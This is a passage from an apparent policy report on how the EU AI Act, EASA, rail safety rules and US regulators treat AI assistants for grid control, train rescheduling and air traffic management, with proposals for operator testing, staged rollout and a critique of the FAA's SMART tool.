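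Annex III of the EU AI Act does not include railways or air traffic control among its infrastructure uses. Rail interoperability law is in Section B of Annex I, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the laws in that section.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

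The last column of this table is an interpretation of these rules, not an official ruling.

| System | Entry in the AI Act | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid congestion assistant | Annex III, electricity supply | Not high-risk if it only advises, high-risk if it switches lines by itself to protect the grid |
| Train rescheduling tool | Annex I, Section B, rail interoperability | Not high-risk while separate signalling prevents collisions |
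| Airspace sectorisation tool | None that clearly fits | Not high-risk, unless it assigns work by controllers' personal characteristics |

### When a congestion assistant is high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026, treat an AI system as a safety component of critical infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The company using it must also be one that its government has designated as a critical entity, which a national grid company is likely to be.

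The European Commission describes an AI, similar to a congestion assistant, that predicts an outage and warns the control room so that the operator can switch loads to prevent it. The Commission does not consider this AI high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options and a false warning causes no outage. By that reasoning, GridOptions would not be high-risk either.

The boundary is less clear in other examples, including two that a developer would struggle to tell apart. The first is an AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists it as high-risk. The Commission also describes an AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check, but concludes that this one has no direct safety function.

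The focus on physical integrity also fits the grid poorly. As described earlier, protective equipment can work as intended while customers lose power. The Commission counts a backup system that protects the equipment as a reason against high-risk status, but such a backup may do nothing to prevent a blackout.

The failure test could bring more assistants into the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply it to an AI that makes household gas appliances more efficient. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. An assistant that recommends switching to save redispatch costs could similarly endanger people if its advice blacked out a city. It is unsettled whether an operator's approval of the advice breaks the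 link between the assistant's failure and the danger. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company that expects to move from AI that gives advice to AI that takes control under human supervision should therefore build its system to meet the high-risk requirements from the start. Logs, documentation and a way to stop the system would cost more to add later.

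A tool that does not use machine learning may still fall under the Act. The Omnibus's list of AI technologies, which authorities use when they appoint assessment bodies, includes systems based on search and optimisation. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some conventional optimisation, so tools like GridOptions and Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant need a case-by-case check.

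### Trains and airspace

A rescheduling tool is meant to keep trains punctual, which is not a safety function. If it fails, signalling still keeps the trains apart, and the European Commission does not count inconvenience or a minor loss of service as danger. The Commission's railway example of a safety component is an onboard AI system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. The argument that a rescheduling tool is not a safety component is weaker where staff would use it to authorise train movements during a signalling failure.

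Annex I covers the EU's main aviation law only where it concerns unmanned aircraft and the equipment to control them remotely, which is narrower than general descriptions suggest. It does not cover a tool for splitting air traffic control sectors. The Act's requirements can still apply to such a tool through aviation rules, because the Commission has to consider those requirements when it regulates AI safety components in air traffic management. The Omnibus extended this duty to further parts of aviation law.

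Both tools could also count as high-risk employment systems. Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks at work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A sectorisation tool that only counts available teams seems unaffected, but one that gives the busiest sector to the controller with the best record or the least fatigue might be covered. The same applies to the "mirroring" functions described earlier if managers use them to evaluate dispatchers.

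### The dates after the Omnibus

The original date for most high-risk duties was 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, including the Act's changes to rail and aviation law |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, such as electricity |
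| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I, such as rail |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. A grid company could therefore introduce an assistant in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for years if it made no significant changes to the design. The exemption spares companies from recertifying working systems, but it also gives them an incentive to rush tools into service and leave faults unfixed.

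Companies that supply or use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, even when the tools are not high-risk. The Omnibus softened this duty, and companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are illustrative.

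| The overseer must be able to | In a grid control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it | Know that its plans are poor when a storm arrives early, and notice when its data are stale |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI | Practise with wrong recommendations in a simulator |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "112%" is a measurement or a forecast |
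| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Choose another plan without needing a manager's permission |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt a switching sequence without leaving a substation half switched |

The last requirement takes the most engineering. If the AI has opened one breaker and is about to close another, stopping it immediately could be more dangerous than letting it finish. The designer has to define safe stopping points in advance and decide who controls the grid after a stop.

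Critics of human oversight argue that people cannot oversee an AI as fast as it acts. Suppose an AI acts ten times an hour and an operator needs nine minutes to understand and test each action, as in the earlier handover example. Each hour's actions would take 90 minutes to check, and operators had far less than nine minutes for each decision during the Iberian blackout.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action an AI system takes, although the objection to that kind of approval is sound. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. People must confirm individual results only for certain remote biometric identification systems, and normally two people must do so. The operator of a fast grid controller could set its limits beforehand, stop it when it behaves oddly and review its actions afterwards.

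The drawback of this answer is that reviewing an action after a blackout does not prevent the blackout, so the limits set beforehand and the automatic safety layer have to provide most of the protection. Zinsli and colleagues' doubt that people can judge an AI's advice at all is also harder to answer than the point about speed. A provider could supply every function in the table and still have overseers who approve everything. The only convincing evidence of effective oversight is a test in which operators face wrong actions, with realistic time limits, and stop enough of them. If operators fail this test, the AI should have less authority.

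### What the company using the AI must do

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions and use suitable input data where it controls them;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
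- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing the system.

A control-room dispatcher who is formally allowed to override the AI, but has to justify every override to a manager, does not really have the authority to do so.

A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident, which the company must report within two days of learning of it. Investigators may barely have established what the AI recommended by then, which is a practical reason to log every recommendation along with the data behind it.

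Network companies that develop their own tools are providers as well as deployers. For a high-risk grid assistant, they would also need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The Act lets providers of infrastructure systems in Annex III do that assessment themselves. An outside audit would be more convincing, because a company under pressure to relieve congestion is poorly placed to assess its own tool.

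### EASA's levels and its unfinished rules

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, grades AI by how much authority the person keeps. The table applies its levels to sectorisation.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI gathers and analyses information | Forecasts traffic in each sector |
| 1B | AI supports the person's decision | Proposes three layouts |
| 2A, cooperation | AI carries out tasks towards the person's goal, in a fixed division of work | Prepares and loads the layout the supervisor has asked for |
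| 2B, collaboration | Person and AI share the situation and adjust the plan together | Negotiates with the supervisor when to open a sector |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, and a person can override it | Changes sectors by itself while the supervisor watches |
| 3B | AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Changes sectors with no supervisor |

Level 1 corresponds roughly to AI-assisted human control, level 2B to joint decision-making and level 3A to AI control under human supervision. The step from 2A to 2B is larger than the labels suggest, because collaboration at level 2B requires the AI to have some picture of what the supervisor knows and intends, and the developer has to show that this picture is good enough.

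EASA groups its trustworthiness requirements into four blocks. In the first, the applicant analyses what the system is for, the conditions in which it may operate, and its safety, security and ethical risks. The second, AI assurance, covers the evidence that the data, training and testing were sound. The third covers human factors, including explanations that suit the operator's task. The fourth covers measures, such as a conventional backup, against the risk that remains because nobody can fully explain or verify the model.

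EASA's second concept paper, from March 2024, covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed, which excludes an assistant that learns from every correction by a supervisor. The AI Act is more flexible, because changes that the provider plans in advance and includes in the first conformity assessment do not trigger a new one. Providers must also guard against feedback loops between the AI's advice and its later training data. These conditions could be easiest to meet in the low-risk settings suggested earlier for faster learning.

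EASA is still developing its rules on AI. Its rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, responds directly to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal prepares for AI assistance (level 1) and human-AI teaming (level 2), and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

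EASA also took comments on a third issue of its concept paper until 12 August 2026. That September, it still listed the issue as proposed in a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). The consolidation phase of the agency's plan runs to 2027 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

Developers of a sectorisation tool can therefore work from detailed guidance while the AI rules are being developed. Existing law requires an air navigation provider that changes its operational systems to assess the effect on safety and notify its authority, which decides whether to review the change.

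### Rail safety approval

A European railway that introduces a rescheduling tool follows the common safety method, a general procedure for changes. The company first decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. To judge significance, it considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the technology is, how easily staff can monitor or reverse the change, and how the change combines with other recent ones. Signalling would limit the harm a learned rescheduler could cause, but the tool's novelty would count towards classing the change as significant.

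For a significant change, the company identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can apply recognised codes of practice, compare the system with one already proven safe, or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent body then assesses the work.

Under the explicit route, where a technical failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the benchmark is one failure in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years. No simulator campaign on a learned policy could demonstrate that rate statistically, which is why railways keep AI away from the signalling itself. A rescheduling tool that can only send requests to a conventional interlocking need not meet this benchmark if the company can show that no request bypasses the interlocking.

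The Omnibus also lets EU countries allow live tests of high-risk AI under the laws in Section B, following a plan that the provider and the authority agree on. The AI Act would not normally cover SBB's tools, which are used only in Switzerland, outside the EU. Other laws may matter more for a tool that is not high-risk. The duty to treat train operators equally has already shaped Deutsche Bahn's assistant more visibly than any AI rule has.

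### The United States

American grid rules focus on the operator's duties and largely leave the choice of technology to the operator. NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, requires transmission companies to staff their real-time positions with certified operators. The companies must also assess the state of the grid, including possible failures, at least every 30 minutes. An AI could help with that assessment, but the company remains responsible for any errors. NERC's cybersecurity standards may also apply to the computers the AI runs on.

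This approach avoids arguments about what counts as AI or as a safety component. But a certified operator can satisfy the staffing rule as easily with a poor AI assistant as with a good one.

The Federal Aviation Administration both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, through separate offices. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance concentrates on aircraft and their operation. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and the two need different kinds of assurance. The agency favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it.

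### From a checklist to a measurable requirement

Legal duties such as "effective oversight" are too vague to program or test. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), published in 2020 by an expert group the European Commission appointed, can help make them concrete. Its questions cover seven areas, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. Organisations usually answer them about an existing system, when the problems they reveal are expensive to fix. Leyli-abadi and colleagues instead ask them during design and turn each one into a measurable requirement.

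One ALTAI question is whether the developer has procedures to keep users from over-relying on the AI. "Yes, we train them" would be an acceptable answer on a checklist. For a grid assistant, the question could become a requirement in four steps, with invented thresholds:

1. **Define the failure.** The operator carries out a recommendation that would break the N-1 rule, although the information on screen was enough to detect this.
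2. **Write the requirement.** Operators must reject at least 80% of such recommendations within the time available, and accept at least 90% of the correct ones.
3. **Design for it.** The assistant shows the predicted loading after each possible failure next to its recommendation.
4. **Test it.** Eight operators each face ten wrong recommendations, hidden among many correct ones, in a simulator.

The second half of the requirement prevents an operator from passing by rejecting everything. The test also needs a pass mark above 80%, because a weak group could reach 80% by chance. With 80 wrong recommendations, the operators would have to catch at least 71 for the company to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 80%. This assumes that the 80 results are independent, but one operator's ten answers probably resemble each other, so a real test would need more operators.

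Leyli-abadi and colleagues combine the list with a method from disaster management that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In this example, the hazard is a wrong recommendation, the exposure is the part of the grid it can affect, and the vulnerability is an operator who has lost the skill to notice the error. A company that cannot make the AI more accurate can still restrict it to one region or have operators practise more without it. This makes the method more useful than the checklist, which identifies problems but not where to intervene. They have not yet applied the full process to GridOptions, and say that a comprehensive risk assessment is a first step they still need to take.

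### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. When people trust a colleague, they expect goodwill or a sense of obligation, and feel betrayed if the colleague lets them down. An AI has no motives or moral duties, so it cannot betray an operator even when it fails. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot trust it, and that talk of trust draws attention away from the people who are responsible.

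Leyli-abadi and colleagues respond by redefining trustworthiness as compliance with specific ethical requirements and dropping the comparison with trust between people. Mussi and colleagues use the term similarly, for a set of properties that includes safety, robustness, transparency and fairness.

Engineers can work with that definition because they can test each property. But most of the philosophers' point still stands, because people have good reason to rely on a system that meets a list of requirements, and "reliable" would describe it less confusingly. A control room operator who hears that the assistant is "trustworthy" may also check it less than one who hears that it caught 71 of 80 test cases and missed nine.

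## Testing with operators and going into service

An AI assistant can meet every legal requirement without improving operators' decisions. To find out whether it helps, a company has to compare operators alone, the AI alone, and both together on the same scenarios. A trial that doesn't test the AI alone can show that operators do better with it, but not whether the AI would do even better without them.

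The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong in the test. The figures in this table are invented.

| Correct decisions | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 80% | 70% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% |
| Operators with the AI | 95% | 50% |

Suppose the designers make the AI wrong in a quarter of the test cases, to see whether operators notice. In this example, operators alone get 77.5% of decisions right, the AI alone gets 75% and the pair gets about 84%. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases in service, operators alone get about 80% right, the AI alone gets 98% and the pair gets about 94%. With these numbers, the pair does better than the AI alone only if the AI is wrong in more than about 9% of cases.

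Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally harmful. When 2% of the advice is wrong, operators make 4.9% of all decisions worse by rejecting good advice and improve 1% by correcting bad advice. Keeping them in charge is still worthwhile if following bad advice does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That is easy to believe on the grid, where following bad advice can black out a city and rejecting good advice usually leads to some redispatch. It is less obvious for train rescheduling. A company therefore needs separate results for right and wrong advice, plus an estimate of the harm from each kind of mistake.

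### AI4REALNET's 62 indicators

AI4REALNET has written an evaluation protocol for all three domains. CORDIS reports that it contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns that apply them in simulated environments. This table lists some of the areas the indicators cover, with illustrative ways to measure them on the grid.

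| Area | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Share of its normal performance the AI keeps when sensors fail |
| Recovery after a disturbance | Time until performance returns to a stated level |
| Scalability | Extra computing time on a larger grid |
| Workload | Operators' ratings after each scenario |
| Trust | Operators' ratings before and after the AI makes a mistake |
| Long-term effects | Operators' results with the AI off, months later |

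Using a wide range of indicators is useful because an assistant that relieves overloads quickly may also exhaust the people using it. But if researchers tested all 62 indicators at the usual 5% level, about three would appear to change even if the assistant made no difference. The chance of at least one such false result would be 96% if the indicators were independent. A company should therefore choose one or two main indicators before the trial and treat the others as tentative evidence.

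CORDIS's report on the project's work up to September 2025 describes the protocol but gives no results from either campaign. The GridOptions user study described earlier cannot substitute for those results because it included no comparison condition without the tool.

### Designing the test

Suppose a grid company can spare 36 operators. It prepares two equally difficult sets of 12 simulator scenarios. Each operator works through one set alone and the other with the AI. Half start with the AI and half without it, and each set appears equally often in both conditions, so that the company doesn't mistake the effects of practice, tiredness or an easier set for an effect of the AI. The AI also runs all 24 scenarios by itself.

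If each scenario contains five decisions, an operator makes 60 with the AI. The designers could plant wrong advice in three of these, or 5%. More mistakes would give more data on how operators handle them, but would also make operators more suspicious than they would be in service, so the test would overstate how many mistakes they catch. The first mistake should come only after a run of good advice, when operators are most likely to have stopped checking.

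The mistakes should be of different kinds. In one, the AI uses an outdated wind forecast although a newer one is on the operator's screen. In another, it proposes switching at a substation where a crew is working. In the third, both the AI and the screen show an open breaker as closed. Hardly anyone will catch this mistake, and the company should score it separately because it tests the other safety layers more than it tests the operator.

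The main measure could be the harm each decision causes as the simulation continues, counting both overloads and cost. Secondary measures include how long before the deadline the decision was made and how much of the wrong advice operators rejected. To measure situation awareness, researchers can pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators which line will be most heavily loaded in ten minutes. If experts have to judge a decision, they should not know whether it came from an operator, the AI or both together.

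Six months after the AI enters service, the same operators take a third set of scenarios with it switched off. Their earlier scores without the AI are the baseline. The company should set the date for this test in advance, since people will be reluctant to take operators off the roster to test a tool that seems to be working.

### How many operators and how many trials

Researchers express the size of an effect as d, which here means the average improvement divided by the typical spread of individual improvements. If operators score 5 points higher with the AI on average, and their individual improvements typically differ from that average by 10 points, d is 0.5. By convention, this is a medium effect. The number of operators needed to detect it, when each one works both with and without the AI, is roughly:

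n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 7.84 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 31

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. A correction for small samples raises the number to about 34. With two separate groups and the same d, the company would need about 64 operators in each.

Many control rooms do not have 34 operators. A test with eight, the number in the GridOptions study, can reliably detect only a d of about 1.2 or more, which is an improvement of at least 12 points in this example. It would probably miss a smaller but worthwhile gain, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the AI made no difference. Companies can pool their operators, or make individual scores less noisy by giving each person more scenarios.

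Testing for rare failures takes far more data. If an AI fails on average once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is 0.9999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 30,000. A company that wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials in total.

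An operator who deals with 200 overloads a year would take 150 years to provide 30,000 trials. A simulator can run that many trials of the AI alone, but the trials have to be independent. A simulated week contains 2,016 five-minute steps, but if they all follow from the same storm, they are closer to one trial than to 2,016. The simulator also has to reproduce whatever causes the failures, and it can have loopholes of its own, like the cancelled attacks in the grid competition.

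Multiplying the AI's error rate by the share of errors that operators miss in a test is not enough to show that the system meets the target. Suppose about 3,000 simulated trials without a failure put the AI's error rate below 1 in 1,000, and operators catch 90% of the errors planted in a test. The combined rate would be below 1 in 10,000 if operators caught the AI's real errors just as often, but those may be harder to spot. Human-in-the-loop tests can show how people handle mistakes the designers thought of, but not that a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

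### Project Bluebird's exam for AI controllers

Project Bluebird instead gives air traffic AI a version of the simulator exam that trainee controllers take. The partners are NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They have built a digital twin of Britain's en route airspace, a detailed simulation that they check against recorded data. The exam takes place in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS uses for training.

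*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam for AI agents adapted from the one in the five-month basic course at NATS's college. An agent can practise on about 30 exercises. It then controls traffic in three half-hour exercises that the project keeps hidden, as the college does with human trainees. Instructors watch and report on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A certified assessor decides from the reports whether each is satisfactory, and one "unsatisfactory" fails the candidate. The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, which trainees also have to pass.

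Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors could judge a machine consistently by having at least seven of them score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by AI agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean they ranked the runs identically. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, which seems overstated. More reassuringly, instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

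The project has published results for two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon plans each aircraft's path with CMA-ES, the search algorithm described earlier for airspace sectors.

| Agent and exam date | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

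The assessors' comments on safety show why people should do the grading. Neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, so a program that counted only such losses of separation would have given both full marks. But the assessor noted six cases in which Hawk had failed to *ensure* separation, and one unsafe instruction. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot reacts slowly. For example, they may let an aircraft climb only to 1,000 feet below another until the two have passed. Hawk's instructions kept aircraft apart partly because nothing unexpected happened.

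Hawk's developers used the written comments from January to improve it, for instance by making it detect conflicts earlier. Both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. Three is also very few, though enough to expose poor technique.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) mentions five mature agents, including some trained by reinforcement learning, but the two rounds of exams tested only the rule-based and optimisation agents. The exam also covers only the AI alone, which is one of the three conditions. A Hawk that passed could still be a poor partner for a controller who has to work out what it is doing. Even so, a licensing exam is a better standard for an AI than a score its developers invented, and it would be worth copying for grid operators and train dispatchers.

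### From replay to action

An assistant that does well in tests should still enter service in stages, each giving it more authority than the last. The conditions in this table are suggestions.

| Stage | What the AI does | What permits the next stage | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Makes proposals for recorded days, which nobody carries out | Proposals hold up in simulation, including on the worst days | Dangerous proposals that the safety layer misses |
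| Shadow running | Makes proposals from live data, hidden from operators | Error rate as low as in replay, with proposals ready in time | More errors than in replay, or frequent gaps in the data |
| Advice | Shows proposals, which operators carry out | Better results than without the AI, and operators reject enough bad advice | Operators follow too much bad advice, or do worse with the AI off |
| Action with consent | Acts once the operator approves | Long, clean record before the AI may act alone, even on low-risk tasks | Any action without approval, or approvals too quick to be checks |

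Replay is easy, but a recording soon stops being useful because the AI's actions differ from the operators'. If the AI switches at substation 5 at 9:00 and the operators on duty that day did not, the recording no longer shows how the grid would behave after 9:00, and a simulator has to supply the rest. Shadow running has the same limitation, because the operators' actions determine what happens next. It is mainly useful for finding problems that don't show up in clean recordings, such as measurements that arrive late. Project Bluebird plans to add live data shadowing to its digital twin, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026).

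The advice stage is the first that can affect the network or show whether the AI helps. It is also where a company is most likely to get stuck or rush ahead, so the company should write down the limits before the stage begins. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for a tool and announced it will keep making excuses for bad months.

A limit on wrong recommendations has to allow for chance. If the company expects 1% of the advice to be wrong and reviews 500 recommendations a month, it should expect five wrong ones. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about 3% of months, so ten is a reasonable trigger for returning to shadow running. If the true rate had risen to 3%, the count would reach ten within the first month about 93% of the time. A single very dangerous recommendation should trigger the return at once.

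Going back is possible only if the old way of working still exists. A company that cuts staff or drops its older software during the advice stage can no longer go back, even if its plan allows for it. New versions of the AI should start again at replay, although they can move through the early stages faster than the first version.

### The rollout of SMART

The US Federal Aviation Administration has moved much faster with SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The startup Air Space Intelligence developed it under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead and recommend changes to schedules and routes. It is also supposed to show gaps between storms that aircraft could fly through, whereas the FAA now closes large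 rectangular blocks of airspace.

As Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends these to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. SMART does not control aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In this report's terms, SMART is AI-assisted human control at the advice stage.

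The FAA began using SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en route centres on 10 November. By then, the agency said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. One flight from Tampa to Dallas was 42 minutes shorter.

That adds up to 30 hours of flying time over 50 days, from fewer than four flights a day. The total is small, and SMART may not be responsible for it. The savings are measured against the routes the flights would otherwise have taken, which nobody observed. Traffic managers and airlines rerouted flights around storms long before SMART existed. If they would have found two thirds of these routes anyway, the tool saved 10 hours instead of 30. The figures also cover only the rerouted flights, not any others they may have delayed in the airspace they moved into.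 A one-minute delay to each of 1,800 other flights would cancel the gain.

The FAA could answer these objections with a comparison group. It could have introduced SMART at a few centres at a time, in random order, and compared total delays at centres with and without it. Instead, it expanded to all of them at once and gave up the easiest way to find out what the tool achieves. It could still withhold a random share of the recommendations whose only purpose is to save time, and compare delays across all the traffic they would have affected. Time savings are not evidence of safety, so the FAA would also have to report how often SMART's forecasts were wrong and whether its routes overloaded any sector.

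### What lawmakers asked and what officials replied

In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool, writing that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff to use it (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, had said earlier that month that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The lawmakers also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. Counted from the launch, it would have run until 20 December, well after the nationwide expansion.

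On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. The Democrats complained that frontline safety staff "apparently had little to no input into SMART's development" and had received limited training (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). They also feared that the tool could interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has warned for more than a decade that there are too few controllers, which leaves them little time to learn a new tool.

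Officials and the developer answer that people remain in charge. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI". Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, said the AI does the computation and the human operator decides whether to accept its recommendation.

This is a fair reply to the fear that software is directing aircraft. Human review also makes a serious accident less likely, because a bad recommendation has to get past several people and then a controller who separates the traffic. But it does not resolve the complaints about testing and training. A local manager at the end of the chain can reject a poor recommendation only if they have the time and information to recognise it. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that the agency needs a way to verify what the tool produces. The FAA may have done such tests, but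 its announcement of the expansion did not address questions about them.

On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about five hours. The disruption led to cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. Officials and the developer both said SMART was not involved. *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and notes that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Unnamed sources gave CBS News a compatible account for *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), saying that an update to the network that connects the control system caused a reboot and then a crash. The FAA and the developer both have an interest in clearing the tool, but their explanation is plausible, and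 only the timing points to SMART.

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked for the data the FAA had used to validate SMART and for its plans in case the tool fails, and wanted answers by 30 November. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. If the reports are true, they also matter for the evaluation, because the advice stage depends on staff reporting bad recommendations. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.
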